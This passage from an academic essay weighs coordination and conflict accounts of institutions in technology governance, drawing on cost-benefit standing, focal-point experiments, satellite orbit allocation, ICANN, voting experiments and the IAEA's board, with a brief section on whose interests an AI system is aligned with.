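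The 2023 version also let agencies change how much each person counted. Febrizio and colleagues report that OMB recommended a formula, with an elasticity of 1.4, that gives more weight to poorer people's gains and losses. A dollar to someone with half the reference income counts about 2.6 times (2 to the power 1.4) as much as a dollar to someone on the reference income, and a dollar to someone with twice the reference income counts about 0.38 times as much. Agencies still had to publish the ordinary figures, in which every dollar counts the same. Because analysts usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, people with more money have more influence on the ordinary figures, even though those figures look more neutral.

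Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, tried to settle hard cases about whom to count by returning to the method's underlying value assumptions. This could make analysts more consistent, but people who reject the assumptions have no reason to accept the answers. Whittington and MacRae wanted experts to discuss standing with politicians, and accepted that these discussions wouldn't always resolve it. In practice, analysts often seem to make the choice themselves. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, found that most government agencies give their analysts only permissive or vague guidance on standing.

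### The same person as consumer and citizen

After deciding which people count, analysts must still decide which of their preferences count. Mouter, in *The Politics of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, lists this as a separate value judgement that analysts can't avoid. Crime is the usual example, and Zerbe (2018) raises it in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*. Suppose a lock costs 30 and prevents the theft of a parcel worth 50 to its owner and 25 to the thief. The lock has a net benefit of 20 (50 − 30) if the thief's loss is left out, but a net loss of 5 (50 − 25 − 30) if it is counted. Almost everyone would leave it out, but they would be relying on the law of theft to do so.

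The same person may buy cheap flights and vote for a tax on them. The Norwegian economist Arild Vatn argued in *Institutions and the Environment* (2005) that institutions affect which of these conflicting preferences people bring to a decision. In a shop, people usually ask what they want and can afford. On a jury, they have to give one another reasons, so they are more likely to ask what would be right for everyone. On this account, a survey that asks residents how much they would pay for a clean river helps shape the interest it measures, because it invites them to think as consumers. A citizens' panel on the same river might reach a different answer. Lohmann's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1997) similarly criticised the method for replacing political debate with office work on preferences that analysts treat as fixed.

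A Swiss study of nuclear waste supports Vatn. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a village where the authorities were considering building a repository. About 51% said they would accept it. When the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation, support fell to 25%. They found little sign that the generous offer had made people suspect the site was more dangerous than they had thought, and concluded that payment had displaced a sense of civic duty.

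The residents were answering a survey, not voting, and their underlying values may not have changed. Someone who will do a favour but won't take a bribe has consistent values. Still, the result makes it hard for a designer to tell whether the repository is in the village's interest. Half the residents agree if the question is about duty and a quarter if it is about money, so whoever writes the question influences the decision.

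### Can anyone criticise the rules?

Taken literally, the claim that institutions decide what counts as an interest is too strong. People want to stay alive and avoid pain whether or not any rule protects these interests. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that, because people are vulnerable and generally want to survive, any workable legal system must restrict violence. Commons would probably have agreed. He traced his approach to David Hume, who thought that scarcity brings people into conflict, and he described rules as creating order "out of conflict of interests", which implies that some interests exist before the rules.

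But people's wish to survive doesn't determine how much others must spend to protect them. Suppose a filter would prevent one death a year and cost a factory 5 million dollars. Everyone downwind has an interest in living, but the law determines whether they can require the filter or must raise the 5 million themselves. The more defensible claim is that institutions decide which interests other people have to respect, and at whose expense. Vatn adds that institutions also influence some interests, which seems likely for opinions about a waste repository and much less likely for the wish not to starve.

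A more serious objection is that the theory seems to leave nobody able to criticise an institution. If a law gives some people no standing, calculations made under it leave out their losses. An analyst in a slave society who counted only free people's gains and losses could report that slavery was efficient. If every standard comes from some institution, it is unclear what basis anyone would have for calling that report wrong.

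Bromley's reply, in *Sufficient Reason* (2006), draws on the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey. He argued that people always judge rules from within some institution and don't need an outside view. They notice that a rule has results they dislike, imagine alternatives, and give one another reasons until one course seems better than the rest. A belief is good enough to act on if it holds up under such discussion, and people can reopen the question later.

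When a legislature bans child labour, for example, mill owners lose cheap workers, and the children's families could never have paid the owners enough to agree to the ban. The ban would therefore fail a compensation test that started from the owners' rights. People supported it anyway, for reasons they took from religion, medicine and their ideas about childhood, all of which existed outside the factory laws. Once the ban is in force, few analysts would list the mills' lost profits as a reason to repeal it.

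This answers the charge that criticism is impossible, since people can use the standards of one institution against another, but it doesn't show that the criticism will be right. Slaveholders also gave one another reasons, and many found them convincing. Bromley's test is less reliable when the discussion leaves people out, and those without standing are the most likely to be left out. A requirement that everyone affected take part is itself a moral principle, and it needs a better defence than the fact that some community has settled on it.

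### Whose interests an AI system serves

The same question arises when people ask whether an AI system is "aligned", meaning that it acts according to human intentions or values. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that calling a system aligned makes no sense without specifying whose intentions or values are meant. A system can serve one group well and another badly. A model that the developer trains on the authors' work, and that does exactly what customers ask, may be well aligned with the developer and the customers but not with the authors.

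LaCroix borrows the economic concept of a principal, someone on whose behalf an agent acts. A system can go wrong because its formal objective is a poor substitute for the real one, because people can't see what it is doing, or because it serves some principals at the expense of others. Fixing one of these faults doesn't necessarily fix the others.

Predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur, shows how the faults combine. Police can't train the software on all crimes, so they use arrest records. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year, but the police catch 40 offenders in the one they patrol heavily and 20 in the other. Software trained on these figures will rate the first district twice as dangerous, and the police may send even more patrols there. The residents have an obvious interest in correcting the error, but they have the least access to the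 system.

LaCroix therefore holds that institutions such as public consultations, representative bodies and democratic oversight should decide whose interests carry authority. He expects the problem to grow as systems become more general and affect more people, because those people will have less in common. He also argues that nobody can measure the degree of misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives, even in principle. That goes too far, since the arrest figures show a clear fault even without a complete measure of good policing.

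LaCroix claims only that institutions determine whether a developer has to take the authors' interest in their work into account, not that institutions create that interest. His claim is weaker than that of Commons's successors but more defensible, and it is enough to show that engineers can't settle alignment by themselves.

Some philosophers hope to avoid the disagreement over values by having everyone agree on a fair procedure. LaCroix thinks this would help with conflicts over authority but would not remove differences in knowledge and power. For example, the authors and the developer might both accept a panel that sets a fee for training. But the developer would know which books it had used and how much they had improved the model, and the authors would have to rely on what it told them.

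## Evidence: is technology governance a matter of coordination or of conflict?

The authors and the AI developer might both welcome a panel to set a training fee and still care a great deal about the amount. The rival accounts of institutions differ on how common this is. The coordination view describes most technology governance well if parties that need a shared rule seldom care which one they get. If they usually do care, the record should show the struggles Knight described.

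### Five dollars or six

Schelling thought that focal points would work even when people wanted different things, as long as they wanted agreement more. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. In one game, each student in a class was anonymously paired with a classmate, and both chose X or Y without talking. According to the instructions in the *Web Appendix*, each player would receive $5 if the letters matched and nothing if they didn't. In another version, matching on X paid Player 1 $5 and Player 2 $6, and matching on Y reversed these amounts.

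When the payoffs were equal, 76% of the students chose X, so two students picked at random would match 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). When a dollar was in dispute, 33% of those in the role of Player 1 and 61% of those in the role of Player 2 chose X. A randomly chosen Player 1 and Player 2 would then match only 46% of the time (0.33 × 0.61 + 0.67 × 0.39), slightly below the 50% they would get by tossing coins.

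The size of the difference in payoffs hardly mattered. With 10 dollars for one player and 5 for the other, the matching rate was 47%. With 5.10 and 5, it was only 38%, because players tended to pick the letter that favoured the other person, and two players who both give way do not match. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews these results and later experiments.

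Raising the stakes made little difference to people's choices when their payoffs were unequal. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) had 288 students choose once between A and B. When both players stood to get 15 pounds for matching, 98% chose A. When one stood to get 15 pounds and the other 18, only half did, about the same as when the amounts were 50 and 60 pence.

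A more obvious clue helps players coordinate a little. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, asked players to pick the same slice of a pie with one red slice and one or more white ones. The red slice stood out more when there were more white slices.

| Experiment | Matching rate, equal payoffs | Matching rate, slightly unequal payoffs |
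|---|---|---|
| Crawford and colleagues, X or Y, 5 and 6 dollars | 64% | 46% |
| Parravano and Poulsen, A or B, 5 and 6 pounds | 72% | 50% |
| Parravano and Poulsen, A or B, 15 and 18 pounds | 96% | 50% |
| Rojo Arjona and colleagues, two slices, 10 and 11 pounds | 58% | 50% |
| Rojo Arjona and colleagues, eleven slices, 10 and 11 pounds | 85% | 58% |

Other participants in the pie experiment saw pies of every size. When a pie had only two slices, they chose the red one more often than participants who saw only two-slice pies (77% compared with 53%, with payoffs of 10 and 11). Rojo Arjona and colleagues think people learned to rely on the red slice where it was obvious and then carried the habit over to two-slice pies. A standards body with a long record of uncontroversial decisions may gain some authority over contested ones in the same way.

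Negotiators rarely know exactly what a deal is worth to the other side, so an experiment that announces every payoff may exaggerate conflict. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) hid some of the payoffs. Players who knew only their own payoffs coordinated no better than players who could see that they preferred different outcomes, and possibly worse. Players who knew neither side's payoffs used the clue more, but still less than players who knew that the payoffs were equal.

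Unequal payoffs alone hinder coordination much less than conflicting preferences do. In a game that Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) named "pizza night", a couple must pick the same one of two pizza restaurants, and the wife will enjoy the meal more than her husband at either. People coordinated better in this game, even when one player got 17 and the other 4, than in games where each player preferred a different option. A standard that benefits one country far more than another may therefore be easy to adopt, provided that no rival standard would reverse the advantage.

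### From students to states

Delegates to a treaty conference talk for weeks, can offer one another concessions on other subjects, and usually keep something if the talks fail. Most of these experiments allowed none of this. There was more agreement in the ones that came closer to real bargaining. In a design that Isoni and colleagues describe, two players see valuable discs on a grid and claim the ones they want, and both get nothing if they claim the same disc. With discs worth 6 and 5 pounds, players who could use the rule "take the one nearer to you" could expect to earn 65% of the available money, compared with 49% when neither disc was nearer. The rule helped less as the difference in value grew. With discs worth 10 pounds and 1 pound, it raised expected earnings only from 35% to 37%.

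In a later version, players could see and change their claims for 90 seconds. At least 95% of pairs shared out all the money when the discs were worth 5 and 6 pounds, which left only a small share in dispute. When the discs were worth 3 and 8 pounds and the disputed share was large, only 75–79% did.

Communication can also decide who wins. In a 1993 experiment, the economist Russell Cooper and colleagues had pairs play a game that could give one player 600 points and the other 200. Without communication, 19% of games ended in the outcome that one particular player preferred. When that player could first send a nonbinding message, 96% did. A firm that announces its standard before its rivals may get a similar advantage.

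Diplomats might coordinate better or worse than students. They work in delegations, and Isoni and colleagues report that teams of two used focal points more than individuals did. But Poulsen and Saral (2018), in *Coordination and focality under gain-loss framing*, found that people coordinate less well when they have to divide a loss, especially at high stakes. States that must give up radio bands they already use are in roughly that position.

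People also do not simply take as much as they can. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, a 2025 experiment with 100 participants, at least half the players claimed fewer than all the discs in 20 of the 24 games, even though nobody could lose by claiming every disc.

These experiments give some support to both sides. If even a small conflict stops people from coordinating on their own, an official body that picks a rule is worth more, as the coordination view holds. But the players also care which rule it picks. Experimenters choose how much conflict to put into a game, so we can't learn from the games how much there is in technology governance.

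### Four disputes over communications

International communications is a good source of evidence because radio signals cross borders and everyone loses if transmitters interfere with one another. Krasner compared four cases and found that two of them produced no international regime.

| Field | Who wanted what | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Radio broadcasting | Western governments wanted to broadcast into other countries, and the Soviet bloc wanted a right to refuse | No regime: one side broadcast and the other jammed |
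| Remote sensing (observing the earth by satellite) | The United States wanted to collect and share images freely, and many developing countries wanted a say over images of their territory | No regime: states with satellites went ahead |
| Radio spectrum | At first most states mainly wanted to avoid interference; from the 1970s developing countries also wanted shares reserved for them | A regime formed, and its rules changed |
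| Telecommunications | National monopolies wanted to connect their networks; in the 1980s the United States and others pressed for competition | A regime formed, then opened to competition |

Krasner argues that regimes failed to form where states disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal. The United States could photograph Brazil from orbit without Brazil's help, so it had little reason to accept limits. In 1986 the UN General Assembly did adopt nonbinding principles, which gave observed countries access to the data at a reasonable price but no veto.

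Spectrum was different because a country that ignored the rules could ruin its neighbours' reception, so even weak states had something to bargain with. States agreed fairly easily as long as there was enough spectrum for everyone who could use it. New technologies then changed what states wanted and what they could threaten. Krasner concluded that relative bargaining power mostly decided these later disputes, although he accepted that all the states involved would have been worse off without a regime.

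The description "no regime" needs some qualification for broadcasting. *Property Rights on a Cold War Battlefield* describes stations such as Voice of America and Radio Moscow fighting a propaganda battle on Europe's long and medium waves, but it also examines the property rights established in those bands. Governments that disagreed about what a station could broadcast still shared an interest in knowing which frequency it would use.

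Whether telecommunications was a case of coordination or conflict depends on whose interests one counts. Until the 1980s the national monopolies had few serious disagreements, which is why Krasner treats the period as one of coordination. But they agreed on a system that kept international calls expensive, and their customers had no say in it. This conflict between sellers and buyers became a conflict between governments when the United States broke up AT&T in 1984 and large companies began to route their traffic through countries with cheaper lines.

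Krasner's evidence is strong against the idea that better information or cleverer design would have ended these disputes. It is weaker on how common such disputes are, because four cases from one field can't establish a rate, and scholars are more likely to write about a fight over spectrum than about the many frequency assignments nobody objects to.

### Who gets a place in orbit?

A satellite 35,786 kilometres above the equator orbits once a day, so it appears stationary from the ground and a fixed dish can stay in contact with it. Zdravic (1991), in *The Legal Aspects of Access to the Geostationary Orbit*, explains why room in this orbit is limited. Satellites drift slightly, so they need about 0.2 degrees of separation to avoid collisions, which would allow 1,800 positions around the whole circle. Interference is a tighter limit. If satellites on the same frequencies must be 2 degrees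 apart, the busy arc serving North America, from 87 to 135 degrees west, has room for about 24.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that administers the radio treaties, generally assigned orbital positions on a first-come, first-served basis. A country gave notice of a planned satellite, and countries that came later had to avoid interfering with it. The ITU applied the same rule to everyone, but in the 1960s and 1970s only a few countries had the money and rockets to come first. Many developing countries wanted positions reserved in advance. The United States and other early users objected that reserved positions would sit empty and that a fixed plan would soon be outdated.

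In 1976 eight equatorial countries went further and claimed sovereignty, in the Bogotá Declaration, over the parts of the orbit above their territory. Zdravic rejects the claim on scientific and legal grounds, and points out that states had already put some 80 objects into the orbit before anyone protested. When Zdravic wrote, no country had been denied access, though France, India and Mexico had reported trouble fitting their satellites around existing ones.

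The argument for reserved positions did better than the claim to sovereignty. According to Ronalds, in *Plugging-in the Third World*, the ITU's 1979 general radio conference was the first at which developing countries would hold a majority of the votes. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) saw the conference's results as a sign of growing differences among nations over spectrum and orbit. States eventually compromised on a 1988 plan that guaranteed every country at least one position, in certain frequency bands, for a satellite covering its own territory. Outside the plan, the general rule was still first come, first served.

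This was a conflict over who gains, but the two systems also waste orbital positions in different ways. Reserved positions can stand empty, while a queue encourages countries to claim positions they don't need. Around 1990, for example, Tonga filed for 16, kept six, and rented them out. The choice of system therefore affected how many positions were available as well as who got them, so engineers and economists could help even with this dispute.

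The same argument is now taking place over low orbits. Satellites in large constellations fly much lower and cross the sky in minutes, so they don't need fixed positions, but they do need radio frequencies and safe orbits. SpaceX has launched more than 10,000 satellites for its Starlink internet service since 2019. ITU rules require such constellations to keep their interference with geostationary satellites below set limits. The rules also generally require a constellation filed later to coordinate with those filed earlier, and no plan reserves low orbits for countries that arrive late.

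Others have joined the queue with ambitious claims, as Tonga did. Rwanda filed in 2021 for more than 300,000 satellites, and a Chinese institute filed in December 2025 for two constellations of 96,714 each. In 2019 states agreed on deadlines to discourage claims that exist only on paper. An operator has seven years to start using its frequencies. After those seven years, it must have 10% of its satellites in orbit within two years, half within five and all within seven, or lose some of its rights. These deadlines discourage hoarding, but they favour operators that can launch fastest.

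Latecomers still have some power, because a satellite company needs a country's permission to sell its service there. India, for example, didn't license Starlink until 2025. The power to refuse permission gives a country with a large market a much better fallback than a country with a small one.

### Firms that hear about a standard too late

Private bodies write many of the rules that matter most to manufacturers. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed firms in the United States and Europe about how these bodies work. They studied international accounting rules and product standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

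Büthe and Mattli found that standard-setting is highly political, rather than mostly a search for the best technical answer. A firm whose existing design becomes the standard carries on as before, while its competitors may have to redesign products, retool factories or pay for licences. Firms therefore have reason to care who takes part, and they try to influence the standard. They need to start early, because a draft is hard to change once a committee has settled its main features.

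Büthe and Mattli found that firms' influence depended on whether their country's standards organisations could pass on information in time and present a single position. A simple theory of power would instead predict that firms from the largest economies usually win. In most European countries, a single national body for product standards feeds into ISO. The United States has hundreds of competing organisations, so American firms tended to hear about proposals later and have less influence. In accounting, where the United States has one main standard-setter and Europe was more fragmented, Americans had the advantage.

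In this comparison, the same country comes out ahead in one field and behind in the other, which the size of its economy can't explain. This supports Knight's claim that people fight over standards, but suggests that good organisation at home can matter more than a strong fallback. The evidence relies on firms' own reports of their influence, which they may judge poorly. The surveys also provide little evidence about consumers, or about countries whose firms weren't in the sample.

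### A port number and a river

The internet's system of names needs a single "root", the master list of endings such as .com and .org. If two lists gave .com to different operators, emails to the same address might reach different people depending on which list the sender's computer used. Anyone can set up a rival root, and several groups have, but few people use them because few others do. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, has coordinated the list since 1998.

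Some technology governance is almost pure coordination. Programs find one another on the internet partly through port numbers, and which number a program has doesn't matter as long as everyone uses the same one for it. In July 1995 the Finnish programmer Tatu Ylönen requested port 22 for a program he had written for logging in securely to distant computers. He chose 22 because it was free and lay between the numbers of two older programs that his was meant to replace, and he received it the next day.

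The ending .amazon took much longer to settle. The retailer Amazon applied for it in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to a region and its people, and ICANN rejected the application in 2014 on the advice of its committee of governments. Amazon appealed, and in 2017 a review panel found that ICANN had given too little reason for refusing. Amazon offered the eight countries of the Amazon basin a few addresses under the new ending and promised not to use certain culturally sensitive names. The company and the countries couldn't agree on terms, and in 2019 ICANN decided to let Amazon have the ending.

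Nobody in this dispute threatened to split the root, which would have left everyone worse off. But agreeing on the need for one list didn't help to decide who should control an entry on it. Amazon had trademarks, while the countries relied on a geographical and cultural connection that ICANN's lists of protected place names didn't recognise. As Bromley would have predicted, the bargaining depended on which of these claims ICANN treated as an entitlement.

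### When a shared rule is worth far more than the quarrel

Even contested choices can leave everyone much better off. In 1884 delegates from 25 countries met in Washington to choose a prime meridian, the line from which maps measure longitude. France wanted a neutral line that would cross no great power's territory. But about 72% of the world's shipping, by tonnage, already used charts based on Greenwich, and a neutral line would have made those charts obsolete as well as the French ones. Greenwich won by 22 votes to one, with France and Brazil abstaining. France did not adopt Greenwich time until 1911, and even then its law defined it as Paris time minus 9 minutes and 21 seconds.

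France lost some prestige and had to print new charts, but few people today could name anything else it gave up. Ships of every country gained a common reference. Greenwich was chosen more because it was already widely used than because of any argument about fairness, and that existing use also made it the cheapest choice for the world as a whole.

More money was at stake in shipping containers. In the 1950s the American company Sea-Land used 35-foot containers, while its rival Matson used 24-foot ones. The sizes that ISO adopted in the 1960s, including 20 and 40 feet, suited neither company. But their losses from the choice of length were small compared with the gains from containers, which the economists Daniel Bernhofen, Zouheir El-Sahli and Richard Kneller later estimated had raised trade between industrial countries several-fold over 20 years. Dockworkers lost far more than either company,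 but containers of any length would have caused those losses.

### Measuring the stakes before the talks begin

One can estimate whether a given technology presents a problem of coordination or of conflict. Suppose two drone firms, Alder and Birch, would each gain 2 million dollars from a common signal, and refitting a drone to use the other firm's signal costs 50 dollars. Alder has 10,000 drones in service and Birch has 30,000. Adopting Alder's signal would cost Birch 1.5 million dollars, or three-quarters of its gain, while adopting Birch's would cost Alder 500,000 dollars.

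| Situation | Birch's net gain from adopting Alder's signal | Alder's net gain from adopting Birch's signal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has sold any drones | 2 million | 2 million |
| Refitting costs 50 dollars a drone | 0.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Refitting costs 80 dollars a drone | −0.4 million | 1.2 million |

Before either firm has sold any drones, they have no reason to disagree about which signal to use. If refitting costs 50 dollars a drone, both still gain from either signal, but each clearly prefers its own. At 80 dollars, Birch would rather have no common signal than adopt Alder's. Choosing Birch's signal costs the two firms less in total, and Birch could afford to pay for Alder's refit, so a deal is still possible if Alder trusts Birch to pay.

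The most important quantities are therefore the cost of switching, the number of units already in use, and the share of the joint gain that depends on which rule the parties choose. Researchers can estimate all three before negotiations begin. If the conflict view is right about a technology, we should expect firms and governments to back the rule that suits their existing equipment, and to hold out longer when more of the gain is in dispute. If they instead support rules that would cost them money to adopt, or accept the first workable proposal, the coordination view fits better.

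Patents complicate this, because a firm that owns the standard can collect royalties even from companies with nothing to refit. Agreeing early lowers the cost of switching but doesn't remove such advantages. Early agreement also works better for some rules than for others. Two AI companies that haven't yet built systems for reporting accidents should easily agree on the format of a report, but they may find it much harder to agree on what counts as an accident, since a broad definition would cost more for the company that has more accidents.

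## Evidence: do voting rules, and who chose them, change results?

If two AI companies disagree about what counts as an accident, their industry could vote on a definition, or a regulator could impose the same one. If people obey a rule only because of its penalties, who chose it should make no difference to whether they obey. Historical cases are a poor test of this, because the rules people choose usually differ from the rules others impose on them. In a laboratory, experimenters can keep the rule the same and change only who chose it.

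### The same fine, by vote or by computer

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, put 276 students at Brown University into anonymous groups of four. In each round, a student met another member of the group and both chose whether to cooperate. They got 50 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that student got 10 and the other got 60. A student who cared only about points would therefore never cooperate, and by the tenth round only 7% of students cooperated.

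The groups then voted on whether to cut the 60 to 48, which amounts to a fine for exploiting a cooperative partner. With the fine, a student earns more by cooperating with a partner who cooperates (50 against 48), but still earns less by cooperating with one who doesn't (10 against 40). If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns an average of 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) and refusing earns 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better only if *p* is above 30/32, or about 94%, so the fine gives students a reason to cooperate only when they are nearly certain their partner will too.

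Groups that voted for the fine probably contain more cooperative people than groups that had it imposed, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. The computer therefore chose at random whether to count each group's votes. If the votes didn't count, it also chose at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had counted, but not how the group had split. Dal Bó and colleagues could then compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs.

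| Share cooperating in the next round | Group's votes decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Fine applied, student had voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Fine applied, student had voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| No fine, student had voted for it | 24% | 24% |
| No fine, student had voted against it | 15% | 4% |

The 24-point difference among the fine's supporters is large and unlikely to be chance. Opponents at first behaved the same either way. (The gap in the bottom row is within the range of chance.)

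Supporters might have cooperated more after a successful vote because they learned from it that others in the group also wanted the fine. To check this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran more sessions in 2009, in which some students with an imposed fine learned that at least two members of their group had voted for it. Supporters who knew this cooperated 62.5% of the time, well below the 82% after a successful vote. On these figures, this information accounts for about a fifth of the effect.

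The content of the rule affected cooperation more than how it was chosen. Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted to adopt the fine than in groups that voted to reject it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 36 of those points to the fine itself, 14 to the group having chosen it, and 4 to differences between the people in the two sets of groups.

A second way of removing the selection problem gave a weaker result. When a group split two against two, the computer tossed a coin to decide the outcome, even when the votes counted, so these groups should have been alike. They cooperated 52% of the time when the fine came from the vote and 44% when it was imposed, but only 11 of these groups had a fine, too few to rule out chance.

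*The Democracy Effect* reanalyzes the 2010 data with a different statistical method and confirms the effect. It also reports a new experiment in which people worked at a task, their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort, and voting made no difference. One explanation is that voting makes people more confident that others will cooperate, which wouldn't matter to someone working alone. If so, the result supports the coordination view, since the vote would be acting as a focal point. But the two experiments differ in several ways, so they can't establish this.

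People also don't always vote for rules that would help them. Of the 276 students, 47% voted against the fine, although it made a better outcome possible. Dal Bó's later review, *Experimental Evidence on the Workings of Democratic Institutions*, describes an experiment in which support for efficient rules may have depended on how well people understood the situation.

Dal Bó and colleagues doubt that the finding from groups of four applies directly to nations. Another difficulty, as Langenbach and Tausch point out, is that laws often stay in force for generations, so most people who live under a law never voted on it. Similarly, most governments never voted on the treaties that govern nuclear technology.

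### Who sits on the nuclear agency's board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which people often propose as a model for AI, began work in 1957. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. Its Board of Governors makes most decisions. The outgoing board designates some countries for the next board because their nuclear technology is advanced, and a conference of all member states elects the others.

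The states that expected to be designated wrote the first draft. In 1955 the United States and seven other countries with nuclear technology or uranium proposed a board of 16, with ten seats for the main contributors of materials and skills. According to *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), written by two men who had advised the American side, countries with neither the technology nor uranium could comment on drafts but took no direct part until the final conference in 1956. By then the negotiating group had grown to 12, including the Soviet Union and India, and the proposed board to 23, with ten members to be elected.

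Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces the objections through the agency's archives. Burma feared a "monopoly" by a few countries, and Denmark feared a division of nations into unequal groups. India warned of "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. But India was also the first to propose dividing the world into eight regions. Under the final text, each region without any of the five most advanced countries got a designated seat for its own most advanced member. In South Asia that was India, so it didn't have to win an election.

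At the conference, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for a guarantee that two of the elected seats would go to Africa and the Middle East. The vote was 26 to 26, so the proposal failed. All 12 negotiating states had urged the conference not to change their compromise, and the conference approved the article on the board by 71 votes to one.

Bechhoefer and Stein's explanation for all this fits the coordination view. The agency would depend on a few countries for its nuclear material, and those countries would be unlikely to hand it over to a body they didn't trust. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, while the Soviet Union had offered 50 kilograms of fissionable material and Britain 20. *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* likewise treats the success of the talks as the most significant fact about them, since the two superpowers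 managed to agree on something so sensitive.

But if the purpose was to reward contributions, the clause is badly written because, as Bechhoefer and Stein observe, the five most advanced countries could keep their seats without contributing anything. The negotiators had considered weighting votes by contribution but dropped the idea, largely because they couldn't agree on how to value different materials. The conflict view predicts this clause better. The seats went to states that the agency needed and that could manage without it, above all the United States, which was already arranging to supply more than 35 countries directly. Despite that advantage, the United States had only one vote, the same as Canada.

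| Board | Designated seats | Elected seats | Designated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 52% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 35% |
| Current statute | 13 | 22 | 37% |
| 1999 amendment (not in force) | 18 | 25 | 42% |

The designated members of the IAEA's board could at first outvote all the others, though they included both superpowers and seldom formed a single bloc. Under the current statute, the board sets the budget by a two-thirds majority. If all 35 members vote, 12 can block it, so the 13 designated members could do so alone. The 1999 amendment would raise their share of seats again, although its supporters wanted it partly to improve representation.

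The wording of the rules did matter. Three of the ten elected seats in 1957 belonged to no particular region. South Africa later said that the negotiators had privately agreed to give one of them to Africa and the Middle East, but Guatemala, Peru and Turkey won all three. The conference elected no African country in 1961 or 1962, and the board could offer Ghana and Tunisia only seats without votes. An amendment that took effect in 1963 guaranteed the region three elected seats, which Congo, Iran and Morocco held that autumn. The written guarantee secured seats that the private understanding had not, although newly independent countries were joining the agency in those years and the region might have won more seats anyway.

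Some requests moved much faster than others. African, Middle Eastern and South Asian countries began asking for more seats in 1977, when Africa had 23% of the agency's members but 15% of the board. They were still waiting in 1984, when the members quickly approved an extra designated seat to make room for China. The broader amendment of 1999 needs acceptance by two-thirds of member states, or 120, but only 68 had accepted it by 2025. Mayhew also counts 12 members that can't stand for election because they belong to no regional group. Kazakhstan was in the same position until 2025, when it joined the Far East group after threatening to contest a seat the Philippines expected to fill.

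A coordination theorist could reply, probably correctly, that everyone gains from having China on the board. But by the same reasoning, a country's claim to a seat grows with the trouble it could cause if left out. We also can't tell from the history whether a board with fewer designated members would have inspected more strictly or spread technology further. There is only one such agency, and the distribution of nuclear technology that shaped its board also affected how well it worked.

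### Who has to let inspectors in

Joining the agency doesn't by itself oblige a country to accept inspections. Under the 1957 statute, the agency inspects the projects it assists, and inspects other activities only if the states concerned request it. Countries with plenty of their own nuclear material were unlikely to ask for help, and so were unlikely to be inspected.

India objected to this too. At the 1956 conference, it proposed that countries with military nuclear programmes should get no assistance, since material from the agency would free their own supplies for weapons. The conference didn't adopt this, but India won a concession on plutonium, a by-product of reactors. States could keep as much as they could use, under inspection, for research or in reactors they had built or were building. The inspection rules took up about half of the conference's debates, and this compromise allowed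 the conference to approve the statute unanimously. A country with little nuclear power of its own could therefore bargain successfully when the others wanted its agreement.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 explicitly divides countries into two groups. Members without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material, and the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* counts 182 states with such agreements in May 2023. The five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty, though all five have volunteered to let the agency inspect some civilian sites, according to the Arms Control Association. A US government page on international safeguards says the United States did so to show other countries that inspections wouldn't put them at an economic disadvantage.

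Suppose a country gains 5 when its rivals accept inspection and loses 1 by accepting it. Two rivals without weapons each gain a net 4 if both accept. A weapon state that is exempt from inspection but also reassured by theirs gains 5 and loses nothing. Everyone benefits, as the coordination view predicts, but the conflict view better predicts who avoids the loss. The exemption has some practical logic, because checking whether a state is secretly making weapons is less useful if the treaty already lets it have them. Bechhoefer and Stein thought a world with three nuclear powers safer than one with more than eighty, which is a good argument for limiting the number but not for choosing the states that already had the bomb.

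Powerful states have also changed what the rules mean in practice without amending the agency's statute. India never joined the treaty, and after it tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club. The group later agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, it exempted India, which had agreed to inspection only of the plants it listed as civilian.

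The political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that powerful states often accept formal rules that give others a fair say in ordinary business, but step in informally when something important to them is at stake. His main example is the International Monetary Fund, which has tended to be more lenient with borrowers that mattered to the United States than one would expect from its voting rules. Anyone who compared only the written rules of such a body would miss this informal influence.

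### The seabed treaty and its revision

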